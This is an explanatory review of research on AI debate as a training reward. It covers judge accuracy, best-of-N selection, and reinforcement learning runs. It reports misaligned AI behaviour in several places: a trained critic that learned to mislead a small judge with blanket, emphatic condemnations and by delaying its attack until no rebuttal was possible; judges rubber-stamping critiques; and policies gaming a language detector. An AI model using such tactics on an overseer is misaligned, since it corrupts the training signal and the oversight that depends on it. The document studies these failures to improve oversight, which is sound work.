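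One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge built a new test with three nodes, where the smallest total is 5. The program would also try to build trees for totals of 3 and 4, so the judge rejected it.

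The gpt-oss judge failed in a similar situation. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer is 1, and the critic named that input. The judge incorrectly replied that the program contained a special case for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues measured checking by having Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and mark whether the judge had done its own work. The three judges that improved had done their own work in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from between 61% and 67% without a critic to between 25% and 53% with one. No human verified Opus's ratings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the five pairs cannot show whether one condition matters more than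 the other.

The ratings also cover only verdicts that turned out to be right, but how a judge responds to a wrong critique matters more for training. The researchers later compared each judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies correctly) when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong.

| Pair | Recall when the critic is right | When the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
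| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Some of the drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But the judge that supposedly checks nearly everything has the largest drop, and the researchers acknowledge that much of the judges' behaviour is probably rubber-stamping.

A critique seems to raise the judge's score to roughly the critic's level and no further. Using the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as the label, without a judge, would have given a macro-F1 of about 0.86 for the larger Qwen pair, 0.90 for Gemini and 0.74 for Opus. The judges' scores after one critique were within about 0.02 of these. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter debater model raised the score on the answer alone from 0.661 to 0.801 but left the score after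 a full debate almost unchanged, at 0.837.

An untrained critic can therefore supply most of the information needed for a good label. But developers want a separate judge because a critic rewarded for winning may stop giving its honest opinion.

### One critique is enough at this stage

Speeches after the first critique added almost nothing. In the three pairs that improved, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The smaller Qwen judge changed its verdict more often. Further speeches led it to accept 104 answers it had rejected and reject 28 it had accepted, but its macro-F1 did not improve. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* likewise found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one.

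Stopping after one critique saves money. For the larger Qwen pair, labelling an answer cost about 1.6 cents when the judge saw only the answer, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with a full debate. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that rebuttals are useless in training, where a debater could learn to use the extra turn. Without rebuttals, a critic may also learn to make flawed objections that a reply would have exposed, and this experiment could not detect that.

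### Mathematics and faulty answer keys

The first version of the study left out mathematics because a final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. In one trial debate, the proposer assumed the step its solution depended on, the critic accepted the assumption, and the final number was correct. In June 2026 the researchers nevertheless added about 740 competition problems and checked solutions by their final answers.

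| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The first two pairs did clearly better under debate than under consultancy, and the researchers count them as successes, which brings the total to five of eight. But consultancy made every judge less accurate than it was with the answer alone, because judges accepted fluent defences of wrong solutions. The answer alone is the relevant baseline for anyone deciding whether to add a critic to judge-only training, and only one of the three mathematics pairs, the larger Qwen pair, improved on it. The gpt-oss judge gained nothing, and a full debate lowered the smaller Qwen judge's accuracy by five points.

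Faulty answer keys can distort these comparisons too. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the judge appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate and 30% when it saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to the benchmark, where language models flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task described a range of dates that included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's correct verdict counted as a false positive.

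### Is it still a debate?

A researcher who had worked on the earlier assigned-side experiments raised two objections in an online discussion of the results. One was that macro-F1 favours a judge that accepts and rejects in balanced proportions, so debate might score higher just because consultancy makes judges accept more often. The researchers responded by calculating that, on the larger Qwen pair's code problems, random judges with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy, a difference of about one point compared with the actual gain of 14. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for Qwen on code and about 11 for Gemini and Opus on the puzzles, which answers the objection for those three pairs.

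His other objection was that a critic who is free to agree is part of an elaborate grader rather than an opponent, and that research on oversight needs to test the adversarial case. The researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial. Freedom to agree doesn't by itself make a format non-adversarial, since the original 2018 game allowed it too. The larger difference is that the 2018 game is zero-sum, while the prompts here told both players that they would win if the answer was right and the critic said so.

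The experiment involved no training, so these payoffs existed only in the models' instructions. The researchers plan to train with a scheme in which one player gains and the other loses when they disagree, neither gains when they agree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. Under that scheme, a critic facing a right answer would gain only by convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. Whenever it was likely to fool the judge, it would have the same incentive to mislead as a critic in a zero-sum design. The labels in the tables come from debates in which the critic had no such incentive.

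### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared people and models using the older design with assigned sides. Each of the 100 questions paired a true statement with a false one, and the questions covered ten developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements over three turns of up to 100 words. The human experiments had 507 participants. The table gives each judge's accuracy before and after the debate.

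| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Human judges gained the most accuracy from debate. Under consultancy, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.25% to 48.75%, p = 1.0). Combining individual votes according to confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy beyond the gain from debate. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy under both consultancy and debate, so having an opposing debater did not prevent the loss.

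Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of these facts from their training data, so they had little to learn, but they could still be persuaded to abandon what they knew. In another condition, the experimenters prompted judges with a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from about 4% to 20%. The experimenters also instructed judges in the prompt to change their minds if the reasons were good enough, so these figures partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

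These comparisons measure gains, but a reward depends on final accuracy. People were right less often after the debate than any of the five larger models had been before it. Their gain is encouraging for questions that nobody can answer in advance, but it gives no reason to prefer human labels on questions like the ones tested. The statements are also simple factual claims that no outside expert checked, and judging them is very different from judging a program or a proof.

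### Which kind of error does more damage

Elasky and colleagues treat the fall in false positives as their most important result, but group-relative training also penalises a right answer that the judge rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, gives a simple model in which a percentage-point rise in either error rate weakens the learning signal by the same amount. The signal's strength depends on *J*, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which equals 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. For the Opus judge, *J* is about 0.25 with the answer alone and 0.52 after a full debate. The debate roughly doubled the signal, even though the judge accepted a slightly larger share of wrong answers and its labels would therefore look worse on false positives alone.

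Experiments with random errors suggest that false positives harm training somewhat more than this model predicts. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Averaged over six benchmarks and three runs, the language model scored 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. The difference between the two types of error is only one point.

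*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with language models as judges. The smaller judge accepted slightly more of the correct programs than the larger one did, but more of the programs it accepted were wrong, and it provided a poorer reward. Because it had only one run per judge, the paper does not conclude that false positives are inherently worse than false negatives. However, *TinyV* (2025) reports that automatic checkers often reject correct mathematical answers because of their wording, and that these false negatives distort the training updates and slow learning.

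The effects of systematic errors differ more clearly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a checker that rejected every answer written in English, so almost every correct answer was at first a false negative. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the task, but later than they would have otherwise. If the checker rejects every answer in a subject, the policy can't avoid rejection by changing how it writes its answers, so it learns nothing in that subject.

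When the judge makes a systematic false negative, training therefore pushes the policy toward a right answer in a form the judge accepts, which limits the harm if such an answer exists. When a systematic false positive makes a wrong answer earn more than right ones, the reward no longer pushes the policy back toward a right answer. This supports Elasky and colleagues' concern about false positives when the errors are systematic, but their counts don't separate random errors from systematic ones. Debate can also create systematic false negatives. If a critic finds an objection that works against every right answer to a question but not against some wrong answer, that wrong answer earns the most reward.

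### Label accuracy and the training signal

Even before the policy changes, accurate labels may be of little use for training. Suppose a policy answers an easy question and a hard one four times each, and is right three times on the easy question and once on the hard one. A judge that accepts all four easy answers and rejects all four hard ones labels six of the eight correctly, with a macro-F1 of 0.75. But every attempt in a question's group gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. The judge has told the easy question from the hard one without telling right answers from wrong ones within either group. Elasky and colleagues labelled one answer per problem in their main comparisons, so their scores cannot separate these two abilities.

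Training then changes both texts that the judge reads. The proposer moves towards answers that the judge accepts, as it does in judge-only training. In Liu and colleagues' judge-only runs, a judge's initial agreement with a better judge did not predict the outcome. In a zero-sum debate, the critic also moves towards objections that get answers rejected. In Elasky and colleagues' code debates, critics objected to a right answer in 3% to 11% of all cases. One critic simulated a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter, reported a wrong output, and repeated the claim after the proposer had pointed out the mistake. Untrained critics make such errors by accident, but a critic that earns reward when the judge believes them will make them more often. The judges' low recall after wrong critiques suggests that they would believe many of these errors.

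Training could also make the labels more accurate. A critic rewarded for finding real faults may find more of them, and a proposer facing a capable critic has less to gain from a plausible mistake. Whether training raises or lowers accuracy overall depends on whether false objections persuade the judge more or less often than true ones. Average accuracy across debates between untrained models cannot settle this, because those models have not yet learned which arguments work best on the judge.

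## Best-of-N selection as a cheap stand-in for debate training

Researchers can use best-of-N selection to find out which arguments work best on a judge without training anything. They have a model write many arguments and keep the ones that score best. Arcadia Alignment applied this method to both sides of a debate in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, a 2026 post by Gould, Martin and colleagues. They wanted to test debate formats before running reinforcement learning, where the choice of training settings can hide the effect of the format. Selection also let them strengthen only one player, to see which part of the debate was responsible for the results.

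Earlier experiments selected arguments more crudely. Khan and colleagues scored each candidate speech alongside a stock sentence that replaced the opponent's argument, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* had a language model pick the most persuasive speech. Both experiments assigned debaters their answers. In Arcadia Alignment's version, the proposer writes its own answers and each answer receives many real critiques, so the experiment can measure proposer accuracy.

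### The tree of answers, critiques and rebuttals

For each question, the procedure works as follows.

1. The proposer writes 50 answers.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each answer, 2,500 in total.
3. In the longest format, the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, 50,000 in total.
4. The judge reads every complete branch and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the proposer's answer is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
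5. Selection starts from the last turn. For each critique, it favours the rebuttals that raise the judge's score. For each answer, it then favours the critiques that lower the score.
6. Each answer now has an expected score against the favoured critiques, and the proposer favours the answers with the highest expected scores.
7. The researchers calculate proposer accuracy, which here is the probability that the selected answer is correct.

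In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. Arcadia Alignment also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges. The prompts don't allow the critic to concede or the proposer to admit a mistake in its rebuttal, so the critic attacks right answers as well as wrong ones. This makes the game more adversarial than the one Elasky and colleagues tested, where the critic could agree.

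A full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost around $500 per question at Anthropic's bulk prices. The judge added about $3. Full trees for all 28 questions in the main experiment would therefore cost about $14,000, and one more turn with 20 samples per branch would make each tree about 20 times as expensive. But once a tree exists, the researchers can calculate the effect of stronger or weaker selection by either player without generating more text.

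### The selection formula

Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pool holds *N* answers ranked from 1 (lowest score) to *N* (highest), the probability of keeping the answer ranked *k* is

$$P(k)=\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

The first term is the probability that all *n* draws rank *k* or lower. The second removes the cases in which they all rank below *k*, meaning the answer itself was never drawn. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), assuming that no two answers have the same score. The table shows the result for a pool of four.

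| Rank by the judge's score | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 4/16 | 7/16 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 5/16 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 4/16 | 3/16 | 0.1% |
| 1 (lowest) | 4/16 | 1/16 | about 0% |

If the answers ranked 4 and 2 are correct, proposer accuracy rises from 50% without selection to 62.5% (10/16) at *n* = 2 and 94.5% at *n* = 10. If the answers ranked 3 and 1 are correct instead, accuracy falls to 37.5% at *n* = 2 and 5.5% at *n* = 10. The judge's scores affect the result only through how they rank the answers to each question.

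The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed. The next table gives invented scores for two answers, each with four critiques.

| Answer | Judge's score after each critique | Average, no selection | Average, best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Right | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

One of the four critiques is decisive against the wrong answer, and the other three have little effect on it. Without selection, the wrong answer keeps the higher average, so the proposer favours it. A best-of-2 critic picks the decisive critique 7/16 of the time, which is enough to put the right answer ahead. As in the earlier worked example with a critic, the gain depends on the critiques hurting the wrong answer more than the right one.

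### Why selection might predict training

Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-N selection applies enough pressure to reveal judge hacking, even though selecting the best of ten or twenty samples uses about as much data as a single training step and training takes many steps. They reason that a training step affects outputs only through a small change in the model's weights, while selection acts on the outputs directly. As evidence, they cite experiments in which selection changed the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, and on some tasks accuracy fell as the win rate rose.

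Theory supports using best-of-*n* selection as a stand-in for training when there is only one player. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that a best-of-*n* answer outscores a single fresh sample with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 91% for *n* = 10. No other policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model could improve on that win rate by as much as one percentage point. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) finds that best-of-*n* comes close to the best policy that reinforcement learning could reach under a fixed KL limit. These results describe an ideal policy, which a real training run may never reach.

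The budget is small, however. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-*n* moves a policy by at most

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats of KL divergence, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. The limit is 1.4 nats for *n* = 10 and 2.0 for *n* = 20. In the over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues, this divergence grew only with the logarithm of *n* under selection, but roughly with the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence to get the same gain, and it eventually reached a higher peak in the gold reward. But when they plotted the gold reward against the imperfect reward, the two methods gave similar curves.

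Arcadia Alignment relies on that similarity. They expect the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training, but not the final accuracy, because reinforcement learning moves further along the curve. They acknowledge that the correspondence is less clear with two players. Gao and colleagues optimised a single policy against a fixed reward, whereas in a debate each player's reward depends on how the other plays.

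### What a critic and a rebuttal changed

Ten of the 28 questions were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The rest came from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier collection of the same kind of grid puzzle as ARC-AGI-2, and miniF2F-Lean, whose problems require a mathematical proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Arcadia Alignment kept only questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, so that every question had both right and wrong answers to choose from.

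When the proposer selected against the judge alone, going from one sample to the best of 20 raised accuracy on the ARC puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the proposer's win rate rose but its accuracy fell, so the programs the judge scored highest were wrong more often than an average program from the same pool.

Adding a critic removed this decline on LiveCodeBench. The proposer won less often, and the selected answers were more accurate. The critic also reduced judge hacking on the Lean problems. It changed which answers ranked highest without any change to the judge, which is the effect debate needs to have on a reward.

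A rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC. On Lean, it lowered accuracy but gave the proposer a larger increase in win rate. The post doesn't explain why, but the prompts suggest one possibility. When a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the proposer has to trace its code on that input, and the judge can follow the trace. When a critic claims that a Lean proof uses a theorem missing from the standard library, the proposer is told to give the theorem's name and exact form. A judge that cannot look up the theorem has only the two sides' conflicting claims to go on. Irving and colleagues' original argument requires that the judge can settle the debate's final claim, and many disputes about Lean may not meet that condition.

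Debate also adds text, so the gains might have come from the extra computation. To test this, Arcadia Alignment had Sonnet write new answers with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest debate. The extra thinking raised accuracy on all three tasks. It helped less than debate on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but more on Lean.

The control doesn't fully equalise computation. It matches the length of one debate, but each answer's score in the critic condition uses 50 critiques, and 1,000 rebuttals where the format includes them. The comparison shows that debate can beat a longer attempt at the answer, but not that debate is the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

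The researchers repeated the comparison on 30 questions picked at random from those that Sonnet got right in some, but not all, of 50 attempts. The overall pattern was the same, though rebuttals produced a larger gain on ARC, so the results do not depend on the original filter for hard questions.

### An optimised critic adds nothing measurable

Surprisingly, a best-of-10 critic gave almost the same proposer accuracy on all three tasks as a critic with no selection. Selecting the strongest rebuttals also made essentially no difference. Including critiques and rebuttals in the debate did help, but prompting a model to write them was enough to get the benefit.

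This is hard to reconcile with the theory behind debate, in which pressure on both sides to win makes honesty the better strategy. Moreover, Kenton and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning, debates with a frozen critic did no better than judge-only training. This null result needs careful reading before anyone concludes that developers can leave the critic untrained.

Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive. One explanation it offers is that the proposer was under too little pressure. A prompted critic may be enough until the proposer learns to get past its objections, and only then would a stronger critic matter. In some of the runs with a critic, accuracy was starting to level off or decline at the highest values of *n*, which may be an early sign that the proposer was getting past the critic. Another explanation is that the questions were too easy. With a rebuttal,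 proposer accuracy on two of the three tasks was already near its ceiling, so a better critic had little room to improve it.

Sampling noise also limits what the experiment could detect. Weak selection by the critic hardly changes the order of the answers, so its effect must be small. Strong selection could have a larger effect, but the estimate rests on fewer critiques. With *n* = 10 and a pool of 50, the four most damaging critiques of an answer carry 57% of the weight, and a different sample of 50 might contain a different four. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, critic selection appeared to help slightly once the proposer was also selecting strongly, but the researchers could not distinguish this gain from chance when they resampled the questions, answers and critiques to estimate the uncertainty.

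The comparison also favours the unoptimised critic, because an answer's score at *n* = 1 is the average over all 50 critiques rather than its score after one random critique. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging over critiques had a large effect on proposer accuracy, while favouring the harshest ones had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The null result therefore shows that selecting among 50 critiques adds little beyond averaging them.

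Computing that average usually takes too much compute for a training run. In Kenton and colleagues' design, each of the proposer's alternative answers gets a single critique before the judge votes. The resulting noise would average out over many updates, but each update is less reliable than the scores in Arcadia Alignment's tree. Averaging the judge's votes over several critiques per answer might improve the reward for little extra compute, though nobody in these experiments tried it in training.

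### Two critiques from the tree

The effect on some individual questions was larger than the average. Selecting stronger critiques raised proposer accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems. Arcadia Alignment found that the best critiques on those problems gave a specific input on which the program failed, which was the easiest way to persuade the judge.

In one of these problems, the program must calculate the average number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with *N* arms, each *M* points long, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one example it checked. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, decided that the formula matched all of them by accident, and left the judge's score at 0.59. In a strong critique, the critic looked at two arms of one point each, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that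 the right answer was 4, after which the judge's score fell to zero.

The correct answer is 5. The first move reaches one of the two points, and from there the walk needs four more moves on average to reach the other. The strong critique was right that the formula fails on this input, but it gave the wrong value, and the judge either missed the error or disregarded it. For the same input, the weak critique wrongly calculated 6, which agreed with the formula. Selection led to the right verdict by picking the more convincing of two faulty calculations.

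On another problem, stronger critic selection lowered proposer accuracy. The proposer's program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine, and it used a search that is reliable only if the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises. In the strongest critique, the critic identified this weakness but tested only two inputs, concluded that the program handled both correctly, and asserted without an example that some other input would break it. The researchers found that no critique in the selected group had a working counterexample. When the pool contains none, selection can only reward other ways of lowering the score, which may work no better on wrong programs than on right ones.

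### What selection cannot show

Each tree covers one question, and nothing the proposer or critic does on one question affects its behaviour on the next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a trick that earns reward on a few questions becomes more common on all of them. In judge-only training, Kenton and colleagues saw the proposer learn to impersonate the judge or the critic in almost every answer. They suggest that judge hacking generalises more easily than mathematics because a judge's weaknesses vary less from question to question than mathematical skills do. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that training may select for such universal tricks and that their method would miss them. It would also miss useful general habits, such as a critic learning to test small inputs first.

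Best-of-N selection can also only choose among answers the starting model already writes. A behaviour that appears in one answer in a hundred has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 answers. For a behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand, the chance is about 5%. Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer behaviour in stages, because each update makes the next step towards it more likely. A debate format may therefore look safe under best-of-N selection and still fail after thousands of training updates.

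The judge was also less realistic than a training judge because it had to answer in one word. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers also tried a judge that reasoned before answering, sampling it eight times per debate. With this judge, proposer accuracy rose when there was no critic, and the other results barely changed. Part of the harm from selecting against the judge without a critic therefore came from making the judge answer immediately. The researchers did not repeat this check on ARC or Lean.

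The debaters did not reason in private either, because that would have cost more. This probably weakened the critic most, since it often raised several objections and withdrew them one by one before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic with hidden reasoning could discard the false starts before writing anything. The experiment also used few questions and did not test other prompts, so a different critic prompt might have changed the results.

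Arcadia Alignment consider success under selection necessary but not sufficient for success in training. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker than the evidence that it is not sufficient. On the machine-buying problem, selection could not produce a counterexample that the untrained critic had never written, but a critic rewarded over many problems might learn to find one. A null result from selection is therefore a weak reason not to train the critic.

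## Reinforcement learning with a small judge, where the critic learned to mislead it

Reinforcement learning can show a learned behavior carrying over from one question to the next, which best-of-N selection cannot. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues trained a model to play both sides of a debate about mathematics in front of a much smaller judge. The proposer became more accurate than it did in judge-only training, but the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

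### Four training runs

The debater was Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. A language-model grader measured proposer accuracy, but its scores were not used in the debate reward.

| Run | What determines the reward | Expected result |
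|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | A check against the known answer | Upper limit |
| Judge-only | The judge reads the proposal | Lower limit |
| Two-turn debate | The judge reads the proposal and a critique | In between |
| Four-turn debate | The judge also reads a rebuttal and the critic's final reply | In between |

Wells and colleagues call the second run consultancy, but it is judge-only training because the model chose its own answer. They then repeated the comparison with Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge, so the judge was as strong as the debaters were at the start.

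They had also tried designs in which each debater offered its own solution, but the two often wrote essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. Giving one debater the job of criticising produced more real disagreement.

Each turn was limited to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, as was each piece of private reasoning before the proposal and the first critique. A full four-turn debate therefore came to at most about 4,600 tokens. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and cost about $2.50. A run of 100 steps cost around $250, half the price of Arcadia Alignment's full tree for a single question, because the open model is much cheaper to run.

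### Separate averages for each role

The training program compared rewards only within each role. For each question, it subtracted the mean of the eight proposer rewards from each proposer's reward, then did the same for the critics.

Wells and colleagues describe averaging rewards separately for proposers and critics as a way to reduce noise in the training signal, and their small trials suggested that it helped. Suppose the critic is winning most debates, and the judge accepts right answers 30% of the time and wrong ones 10%. If the two players' rewards add up to one, proposers earn an average of 0.3 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, critics earn 0.7 and 0.9, and the mean over both roles is 0.5. Measured against that mean, a right answer has an average advantage of −0.2 and a wrong one −0.4, so updates tend to make both less likely. Over many samples, right answers still come out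 ahead because the updates reduce their probability less, but the signal is noisy. If half the answers are right, the proposers' own mean is 0.2, and measured against it the advantages become +0.1 for right answers and −0.1 for wrong ones.

The critic's signal is still noisy because the eight critics in a group respond to eight different proposals, and a critic that happens to face a wrong answer tends to earn more, whatever it writes. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by having several critiques compete over the same solution.

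### Accuracy between the two reference lines

The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose in all four runs. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate led to higher final accuracy than judge-only training but lower than the verifiable reward, as Wells and colleagues had expected. With the stronger judge, accuracy differed little among the four runs. That judge already distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so its verdicts were nearly as good as an answer key and a critic could add little.

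The result with the weak judge is encouraging, but it comes from one random seed, so nobody knows how much chance affected the ranking of the runs. Wells and colleagues say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the judge-only prompts. They distinguish choices that set the starting point of training, such as prompts and initial weights, from choices that determine where it leads, such as the order of turns and the judge's criteria. They suspect the starting point may matter less in large training runs, but expect it to matter in small experiments like theirs. Better prompts could therefore account for part of debate's lead.

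The dataset also left little room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues point out that the debater model could already solve most of MATH. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which they regard as an artificial way to weaken the policy. Some of the rise in accuracy may come from the model learning to write shorter solutions, which it could learn even from a crude reward. Training it to solve problems it previously could not solve would be a harder test of the reward.

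The experiment also lacked a run in which the critic's weights were fixed, so the advantage over judge-only training might come from giving the judge any critique at all, rather than from training the critic. This is a serious possibility because an unoptimised critic did about as well as an optimised one in Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments. Wells and colleagues say they particularly want to run the fixed-critic comparison.

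### Unfounded critiques and late reversals

Wells and colleagues also tracked the judge's accuracy. In the four-turn debate with the Llama judge, accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. With the stronger judge, the decline was slower and smaller.

When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal. It repeatedly used strong emotional language to call solutions incomplete or below the standard of a full proof, whether or not it had found a mistake. A charge of incompleteness is harder for the judge to check than a false claim about a calculation, because there is no definite point at which a written solution becomes complete. The token limit may also have made the charge more plausible, since it forced the proposer to be brief.

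In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned to withhold its attack until the proposer could no longer reply. In its first turn, it said that the proposal seemed correct, so the proposer had no objection to rebut. In its second turn, which ended the debate, it declared the proposal wrong. The extra turns should have let the proposer expose a bad critique, but this tactic prevented that.

Before training, Wells and colleagues adjusted the prompts until the proposer's reward correlated well with its accuracy. The debaters' prompts also included a note about seeking the truth. Neither measure prevented the decline.

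Part of the cause may be how weak judges read criticism. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) traces some of debate's failures to judges that did not engage with the critic's reasoning. The Llama judge was swayed by emphatic language, which looks similar, although Wells and colleagues did not measure how often it checked a critic's claims. The slower decline with the Qwen judge also fits this explanation, but that judge still moved in the same direction.

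### How accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse

The proposer's accuracy kept rising even when the judge was likely to reject whatever it wrote. Each update depends only on how answers to the same question compare, so a critic that makes the judge harsher on every answer does not necessarily change which answers rank highest.

The following acceptance rates are invented. The advantages assume a group in which half the answers are right.

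| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early critic | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Harsh critic | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Judge rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the early critic, the mean reward is 0.7, which gives right answers an advantage of 0.2 and wrong answers an advantage of −0.2. With the harsh critic, the mean falls to 0.2 and the advantages shrink to 0.1 and −0.1, so training still favours right answers, but more slowly. Once the judge rejects everything, the critic's rewards are all equal too, so training no longer pushes it to become more honest.

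The judge's accuracy can fall much further than the training signal. If 90% of the proposals are right, the share of correct verdicts drops from 86% with the early critic to 36% with the harsh one, while the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong proposals only halves, from 0.4 to 0.2. When most proposals are right, a judge that rejects too many is wrong most of the time, even if it still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The debater model was already good at MATH, so the fall in accuracy that Wells and colleagues saw may overstate the damage to the reward.

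Even so, a smaller gap between right and wrong answers takes more samples to detect. If each answer gets a single accept-or-reject verdict, the harsh critic requires about 3.5 times as many samples as the early one for the same confidence. In a group of eight answers, four of them right, the judge rejects all eight about 16% of the time with the harsh critic, which leaves no signal in that group. If the acceptance rates fall further, to 0.03 and 0.01, this happens in about 85% of groups. Learning therefore becomes very slow well before the judge rejects everything.

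The signs can also reverse if the critic finds an objection so effective against right answers that the judge accepts them less often than wrong ones. General condemnation, which the critic uses against right and wrong answers alike, is less likely to do this than a false objection tailored to a particular solution. The continued rise in accuracy suggests that the judge still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones on most questions throughout the run, but this might not hold in a longer run.

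Wells and colleagues note that developers could regularly insert questions with known answers to check whether the share of correct verdicts is falling. The example suggests also tracking the two acceptance rates separately, since the difference between them shows whether the reward still encourages the intended behavior.

### Does the critic's honesty matter?

Wells and colleagues consider it defensible to ignore the critic's honesty because developers would use only the proposal after training, though they would prefer a protocol that encourages both players to be honest. They also say the unfounded critiques may be their most important observation.

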